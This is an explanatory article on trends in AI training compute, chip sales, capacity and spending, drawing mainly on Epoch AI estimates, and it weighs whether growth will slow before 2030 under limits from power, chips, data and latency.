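# Will the growth of AI compute, algorithmic progress and investment slow down?

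## What is measured, and what slowing means

To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs fit the training data better. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and since about 2010 developers have used far more of it each year to train their leading models. Meanwhile, researchers have found methods that reach a given result with less arithmetic, and companies have spent rapidly growing sums on chips and data centers. Epoch AI, a research institute that specialises in such measurements, tracks all three in its *Trends in AI* dashboard. Whether they will slow down depends on factories, power supply and finance as well as on computer science, and the answer can change with the quantity measured.

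### Compute, chips and money

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

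Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database, gives a rule of thumb for ordinary language models: training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training examples × the number of passes through the data. Running one example forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find the corrections takes about four more, which gives the 6. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

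Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They divide their computing power among final training runs, research runs to test ideas (experimental compute), and running finished models for users (inference).

The compute stock is all AI computing capacity installed at a given time, and yearly additions are the new capacity installed in one year. Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widespread in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates come from specification sheets, but real speed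 also depends on memory and the links between chips, especially in inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, has lately grown much faster than capacity measured by peak 8-bit operations.

Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar spent on chips buys. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers assumes capital spending of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works.

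Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies. Totals for the group usually cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page adds Oracle when it compares capital spending with cash from operations. Free cash flow is the cash from operations that remains after capital spending. A company whose free cash flow turns negative has to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on its savings. Lead time is the delay between the decision to build capacity and its use in a deployed product.

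### Algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is a little narrow, since Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay, counts better training data as well as better algorithms, and suspects that data may account for most of the fall.

Effective compute is a run's training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method matches last year's best model with a third of the compute, algorithmic progress was 3× that year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the old method would need for the same result.

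This multiplication works only if the gain is the same for small and large runs. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement grows with training compute. A new design might save half the compute in a small experiment and nine tenths in a very large run. In that case, no single multiplier fits both, and some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from bigger runs.

"Fixed capability" also needs a measure. Researchers often use scores on standard tests. Another measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a stated probability.

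### Converting growth rates

People state the same growth in three ways: as a yearly factor, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For a yearly factor *g*,

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× a year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so compute doubles about every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months.

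| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 68 months |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 40 months |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 25 months |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 17 months |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 12 months |

A factor of 1.5× is growth of 50 percent and a factor of 5× is growth of 400 percent, because the factor includes the original amount. Differences between yearly factors can look small, but they compound quickly. A quantity that grows 3× a year is 81 times its original size after four years, about an eighth of the 625 times it would reach at 5× a year.

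Growth factors from separate causes multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. If compute growth then dropped to 3× a year, algorithms would have to improve 5× a year to keep effective compute growing at 15×.

### Two ways to split training compute

The compute of a training run can be written in terms of money:

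training compute = dollars spent on the run × computation per dollar

or in terms of machines:

training compute = number of chips × useful performance per chip × running time

Chips' useful performance is well below the peak on their specification sheets because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The percentage of the peak that they achieve is called utilization, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

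A run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilization of 40 percent, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). It would take 24 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $48 million, and each dollar would buy 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the dollars spent by the computation per dollar gives the same total.

Suppose the developer now trains a successor with five times the compute. The run uses twice as many chips for twice as long, and each chip does 1.25 times as much useful work per hour (2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5). Chip-hours have quadrupled, so if the rent per chip-hour is unchanged, spending has quadrupled too, while computation per dollar has risen 1.25 times (4 × 1.25 = 5). Multiplying the two results to get 25× would be wrong, because the extra dollars paid for the extra chips and days. The mistake is easier to miss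 in a sentence such as "spending rises 4×, chips improve 1.25×, and runs also last twice as long", which counts the longer run twice because spending already includes it.

Epoch AI uses the money split to attribute most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and some of it to better hardware. The machine split is more useful for questions of physical supply, because it shows what must change when one factor stops growing. For example, Epoch AI sees economic reasons against training runs longer than about nine months. Once runs reach that length, total compute can keep growing at its old pace only if developers add chips, or improve them, faster than before.

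The dollars in the money split are the cost of one run, which in the example above is rent. Capital spending is the full price of the chips and the building, which the owner pays at the start and recovers over years of training runs and inference. A similar calculation works for the stock of compute, where spending on chips multiplied by price-performance gives the capacity added. If spending on chips falls by 20 percent in a year in which price-performance rises by 50 percent, the capacity added is still 20 percent more than the year before, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

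### Three things called slowing

"AI compute is slowing down" can mean that its growth rate, the amount added each year, or the total amount is falling. For example, an imaginary country starts with a stock of 100 units of compute.

| Year | Added | Retired | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 3.0× |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | 600 | 2.0× |
| 3 | 360 | 0 | 960 | 1.6× |
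| 4 | 240 | 0 | 1,200 | 1.25× |
| 5 | 60 | 180 | 1,080 | 0.9× |

Through year 3, only the growth rate falls. The country installs more capacity each year, its suppliers sell more, and total capacity more than triples between the end of year 1 and the end of year 3. In year 4, additions also fall. That would be a hard year for a chip maker, but developers still have more computing power than ever. Total capacity falls only in year 5, when the country retires more than it adds.

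Forecasters who seem to disagree sometimes have different columns of this table in mind. In a 2024 article on training compute, Epoch AI used "slowdown" to describe a drop in the growth factor at the frontier around 2018, though compute was still rising steeply. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions of new chips are still increasing, but that their growth factor has been lower since 2024 than it was in 2023. A fall in capital spending would be more serious for the companies involved, but even that would not necessarily shrink the stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the stock can keep growing for years even if spending is flat.

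Charts add to the confusion because the same growth can look steady on one scale and slowing on another. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, growth by a constant factor each year makes a straight line. Growth by a constant amount each year makes a line that gradually flattens, though it would be straight on an ordinary scale.

### Where the numbers come from

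Company accounts are the most reliable source. Every quarter, hyperscalers report their capital spending and Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products. These figures don't count chips, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates the number by assigning Nvidia's revenue to chip models, with the help of management's remarks, and dividing by estimated prices. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. The Nvidia estimates can be checked against one statement by the company's chief executive, who said that through October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation, in both cases outside China. The revenue method yields 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These figures agree fairly well, but the 15 percent error for Blackwell is large enough to hide a modest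 change in growth.

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes one quarter of a year, or about 12 million if it takes two. Frontier developers rent much of their capacity, so the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers separate estimates of chip use.

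Satellite images and building permits let analysts estimate a data center's computing capacity without sales figures. Analysts count the cooling units and fans outside a building, calculate how much heat they can remove, and from that infer the power supply and the number of chips inside. Permits for backup generators provide a second estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another value, the model's estimate was 77 to 118 percent of that value. The error was larger when its researchers misidentified the type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI estimates that its data covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Outside checks are scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a comparable model but sells it to companies and does not publish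 it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Training compute is the least certain of these quantities. Some developers state it in the paper that describes a model. Otherwise, Epoch AI counts operations from the model's design, or estimates compute from the hardware and how long it was used. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer had published the chip type and about 2,500 chip-days of use. Epoch AI assumed the number format and a utilization of 30 percent, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When such details are missing, Epoch AI may infer compute from test scores, but it warns against using those estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

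Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with 90 percent confidence. GPT-4, whose figure rests on secondhand reports, is in the widest band. If compute grows 5× a year, an error of 3× equals about eight months of growth, and an error of 31× equals more than two years. An error that affects all models equally would not change the measured growth rate, but one that worsens as developers disclose less could make growth appear to slow, or hide a real slowdown. The trend also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI left two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its main trend because most of their compute went into simulating games. With them included, growth after 2018 looks noticeably slower.

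## How AI compute has grown since 2010

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about a billionfold since 2012. That year, researchers at the University of Toronto published AlexNet, an image-recognition network that took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for these two models and some well-known ones in between.

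| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
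| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute grew by an average of 5.1× a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so Epoch AI uses all 428 notable models since 2010 that it can date and whose training compute it can estimate. It counts a model as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Epoch AI then fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time, and the slope gives the growth rate.

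The resulting growth rate is 4.7× a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. Epoch AI's headline figure for the same data is 4.4×. Over 15 years, the two rates lead to a difference of a factor of 2.7, which is within the error of many individual estimates. Individual models lie far from the trend line. The 2023 entries range from about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a small biology model to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, because a paper can be influential without a large training run.

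### Growth at the frontier

The largest models matter more than the average notable model for questions about the limits of growth. In its 2024 article, Epoch AI therefore also measured models that were among the ten largest when released, and did the same for language models alone. Its current dashboard uses the top five language models.

| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% confidence interval |
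|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The slowdown at the frontier around 2018 depends on some choices about the data. Including the two Go-playing systems lowers growth after the break from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the break. Until about 2018, most experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest clusters of chips. Training runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrange.

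Growth in the training compute of language models also slowed. Training compute for notable language models as a whole grew 9.5× a year from 2017 to 2024, but it started far below that of the largest game-playing and vision systems. The largest language models caught up around the time of GPT-3, and their training compute has since grown at about the same pace as that of frontier models in general.

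Epoch AI also checked whether its recommended range of 4× to 5× a year could have predicted the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3, that range gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the release of GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ at the release of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The estimates for the actual models, about 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall within those ranges. The test is weaker than it looks, because the recommended range comes partly from data on the same models. A forecaster in June 2020 would have measured growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the frontier, and projections from those two rates differ by a factor of about fifteen by the end of 2023.

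Other publications often repeat the range without checking it separately. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4× to 5× a year but takes the figure from Epoch AI's article. Some secondary websites give 44× a year, which is probably 4.4× with the decimal point missing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 needed 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, whereas growth of 44× a year would imply about 40,000 times as much.

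### The gap after early 2025

Records of AI training are sparse for the most recent models, where they would be most useful. Developers of closed models, whose parameters are not public, now disclose so little that Epoch AI describes its data on these models after early 2025 as limited. Its table of notable models runs to September 2025 but has no entry for GPT-5, no Claude model after February 2025 and no Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. Most of the latest entries are Chinese models or models that anyone can download.

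In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Someone may have done a run of that size without disclosing it, or the largest runs may have grown more slowly. The dashboard's figure of 5× a year since 2020 doesn't show which, because it is based mostly on runs up to Grok 4.

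Data centers give some indirect evidence about the size of training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single AI site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The largest site now, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If each has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and utilization is 40 percent, the site could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. So enough hardware exists for a training run that continues the old trend, but the owner of a site this large can also use it to serve users, run experiments or rent capacity to other companies.

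Some leading models also appear to have departed from the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. The reason is how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it further, for instance by having it attempt problems and reinforcing successful attempts. Until 2024, pre-training typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

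Around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller training run. A larger run would have needed more experiments, more post-training data and more time, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

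Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training could grow very fast only while it was a small part of total compute. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. That model, GPT-6 Astra, led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the prediction remains unconfirmed, with Grok 4 still the largest known training run that month.

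The GPT-5 case also shows that the best models don't always come from the largest training runs. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even as the largest runs grew much faster. It is also becoming less clear which compute to count as part of a run. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

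### Chips sold and installed

Sales of AI chips are better documented, and by one measure their growth has clearly slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The doubling time rose from under five months to nine.

Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and GPT-4, released a few months later, had convinced companies that they needed far more AI hardware, just as Nvidia was bringing out the H100. Buyers could increase their spending that fast from a low base, but not every year, and the growth of Nvidia's AI sales then settled at about 70 percent a year. Since 2023, the performance that a dollar buys in chips has also grown by about 49 percent a year. Together, these rates multiply to 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth that Epoch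 AI measures.

An average that includes the surge hides this change. For example, Epoch AI earlier estimated that total available computing capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. That rate fairly summarizes the whole period but is too high for growth in sales since 2024.

It is less clear whether growth has slowed again since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for new chips. Its data ran to Nvidia's quarter ending in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Later figures are strong. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier, and announced that its first Rubin system had shipped. This revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips, so it doesn't convert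 directly into computing power. The computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that the capacity added was 2.7 times that added in 2024. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, which implies that roughly 13 million were added that year and 5 million in 2024. The stock can grow faster than additions for a while because it starts small. If additions rose 2.5× in 2026, to about 33 million, and owners retired no chips, the stock would reach about 53 million and its growth would fall to 2.7×. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth would move closer to 2.5× each year.

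By Epoch AI's measure, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in one year, compared with 2.6× for ordinary compute capacity. This faster growth affects how many users a developer can serve more than how large a model it can train.

### OpenAI's capacity

World totals don't show how much compute any one developer can use. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in units of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents.

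| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

Power roughly tripled each year, while computing capacity grew about 4× a year, or about 17× over the two years. Capacity grew faster because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. On these figures, computation per watt rose about 1.8× in two years.

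The power figures come from OpenAI, but converting them to H100-equivalents depends on which chips it was using. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI got a broadly similar result by combining reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 with plausible rental prices. Neither estimate includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add about 25 percent.

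Evidence for the other frontier developers is weaker. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch often has to infer capacity from power or spending. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mainly because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other services. With that much uncertainty about a single date, nobody can measure a trend for DeepMind comparable to OpenAI's.

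OpenAI's capacity has grown at nearly the same rate as the long-run trend in training compute, and faster than world sales since 2024. A developer can grow faster than world sales for as long as its share of world compute is rising. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, which would roughly triple its power again.

### How much came from money and how much from better chips

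Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5× a year. If compute rises 5× a year, each dollar must buy about 1.43 times as much computation as the year before (5 ÷ 3.5). Higher spending then accounts for a little under four fifths of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

Direct measurements of price-performance are close to 1.43×, but they cover different periods. The 5× figure for compute starts in 2020, while the dashboard's 1.49× for chips covers only the years since 2023. Epoch AI earlier estimated the longer trend at 1.35×. These figures are too imprecise to show whether hardware is improving faster than it used to.

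Estimates of cost growth differ too. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. It spread the price of the chips over their useful life and counted only the part each run used. Its data start earlier and end before the most expensive recent runs, so the gap between the estimates may mean that spending has accelerated, but it could also come from differences in method or in the choice of models. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If costs grew 3.5× a year, a successor two years later would cost about $6 billion.

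Price-performance rises in steps because chips come in generations. Suppose a new chip delivers twice as much performance per dollar as the old one, and neither price changes. While only the old chip is available, the average dollar buys the same performance every quarter. When half of spending has moved to the new chip, the average dollar buys 1.5 times as much, and when all of it has moved, twice as much. Average performance per dollar then stays flat until the next generation arrives.

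Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of AI chips barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the B300, a Blackwell chip, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Price-performance growth measured over a single year can therefore be close to zero or close to 100 percent without any change in the long-run trend. For the same reason, a few weak quarters of growth in computing power sold, just before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, are poor evidence of a lasting slowdown.

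### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The same growth can also be split by machines and time. Epoch AI did this for frontier models since 2018.

| Driver | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

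The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, somewhat below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured for training compute in the same analysis. Many models lack a figure for one of the three drivers, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3× a year. Utilization may also have contributed a little, rising about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had a utilization estimate.

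Chip speed in this table is different from price-performance. A chip that is 40 percent faster but costs 40 percent more raises chip speed but leaves price-performance unchanged. A price cut makes a training run cheaper without making any chip faster.

Epoch AI finds that training runs for the five largest language models at any time since 2020 have lengthened 1.4× a year (interval 1.3× to 1.5×, based on 38 models). At that rate, the length of a run doubles about every two years. Longer runs increase training compute without new factories or better chips. If runs stopped lengthening, as they eventually must, and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. To make up the difference with more chips alone, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run by about 2.4× a year instead of 1.7×.

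### How developers divide their compute

The final training run of a leading model uses only a small part of its developer's compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes experiments and final training runs. R&D's share was larger in 2024, and Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of it went to experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, though these figures are based on reported projections. It also estimates that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less to train than Grok 4, so its final training run probably cost less than a tenth of one year's research budget.

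Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they prepared to go public. They also publish most of their models, which allowed Epoch AI to estimate the share of their research compute that went to final training runs. It was a minority at both companies, as at OpenAI. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, as one might expect if companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's was not.

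The largest training run can therefore grow faster or slower than a developer's total compute for years at a time. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are counted. A developer can also make its next model much larger without adding capacity by moving chips from experiments to the final run, though it then does less research in the meantime.

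## The case that growth continues to about 2030

Some analysts expect training compute to keep growing 4× to 5× a year until about 2030. They point out that others have predicted an end to rapid growth several times since 2018, and that the largest training runs have grown more than a thousandfold over that period. They have also found no physical limit, such as a shortage of electricity or chips, that is likely to stop growth this decade. Epoch AI has made this case in the most detail, and its *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that forecasters should extend recent trends unless they see an obvious reason not to. The claim is about what suppliers could deliver if companies kept paying, and it does not extend far past 2030.

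### Four possible limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training compute grew 4.1× a year for six more years, a training run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI then estimates the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow in 2030, with 80 percent intervals.

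| Possible limit | Largest feasible run (FLOP) | Relative to 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1× to 10× |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5× to 25× |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3× to 1,000× |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 15× to 500× |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. This is uncertain because the estimated ranges for three of the four limits start below that size.

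**Power.** A training run needs enough electricity for all its chips at once. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of servers, networking and cooling. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times the power. By 2030, chips would do 4 times as much computation per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to nearly 6 gigawatts.

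A single site could probably supply 1 to 5 gigawatts to a training run. A larger run would have to be spread over several data centers, which would work on different parts of the data and exchange results after each batch. Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 30 of the 90 available for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that 30 and put 80 percent of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. Every step is uncertain, so the full range is 2 to 45 gigawatts. Connecting the sites is a smaller problem, since extra fiber is cheap compared with the chips.

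Developers could also pay for new power plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that power would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips in 2030 even if developers funded all the plants themselves. The grid is harder to expand. Transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants wait an average of five years for a connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the grid would grow no more than utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

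**Chips.** In 2024, the main limits on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and production of the memory itself. Suppliers' plans suggested that output would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. In Epoch AI's median forecast, the largest run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents, excluding chips that belong to other developers or serve users. That would be enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The projected run needs fewer than 20 million, working for six months. Epoch AI considered chip supply harder to expand than power supply, because few companies can make these chips and new factories need highly specialized workers.

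**Data.** A larger model needs more data to learn from. Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind language model, developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a dataset of *D* tokens supports

training compute = 6 × (*D* ÷ 20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

The compute that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size, so thirty times as much data supports 900 times as much compute. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web has about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates, which is enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Text alone would therefore not be enough for the projected run.

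Images and video might fill the gap. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI's central guess is that an image or a second of video is worth 22 text tokens. Adding these 440 trillion tokens raises the ceiling to about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just above the projection. The range for data is so wide because an image could be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and nobody knows how much pictures help a model to reason.

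Epoch AI's estimate excludes synthetic data, which models generate. It works best where answers are easy to check. In programming, for example, a model can write many solutions and the developer can keep those that pass a test. Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating a full synthetic dataset would double the compute needed to train a model. Training on too much of a model's output might also make later models worse, a problem known as model collapse.

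**Latency.** Some steps in training have to happen in order, however many chips a developer owns. A model processes data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one at a time, forward and then backward, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results before they can go on. This sets a minimum time:

shortest possible run = time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

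Larger models have more layers and need more data, so at some size a training run no longer fits into nine months. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but past a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each step. Assuming batches of 60 million tokens and 400 microseconds per layer, Epoch AI put the limit at 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range in the table assumes that batches can grow with the model.

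Latency had looked like the most distant limit on scaling, and Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) still put it far away, at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. But the paper found that a related limit, the movement of data, restricts scaling beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the projected run for 2030. Epoch AI thought developers might reach that limit in about three years. Much larger batches could get around it. The claim that no known limit constrains growth before 2030 therefore assumes some engineering progress as well as more supply.

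The ceilings for power and chips also depend on how much of a developer's capacity can go into one training run. The 2024 study assumed 80 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, AI's power demand is currently split about equally among training, experiments and inference. If the largest developer could use only a third of its share for one run, the 8 gigawatts above would fall to about 3, half of what the projected run needs. A developer could move chips from other work for a few months, but it would serve fewer users or do less research during that time.

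### What Epoch AI has kept and changed

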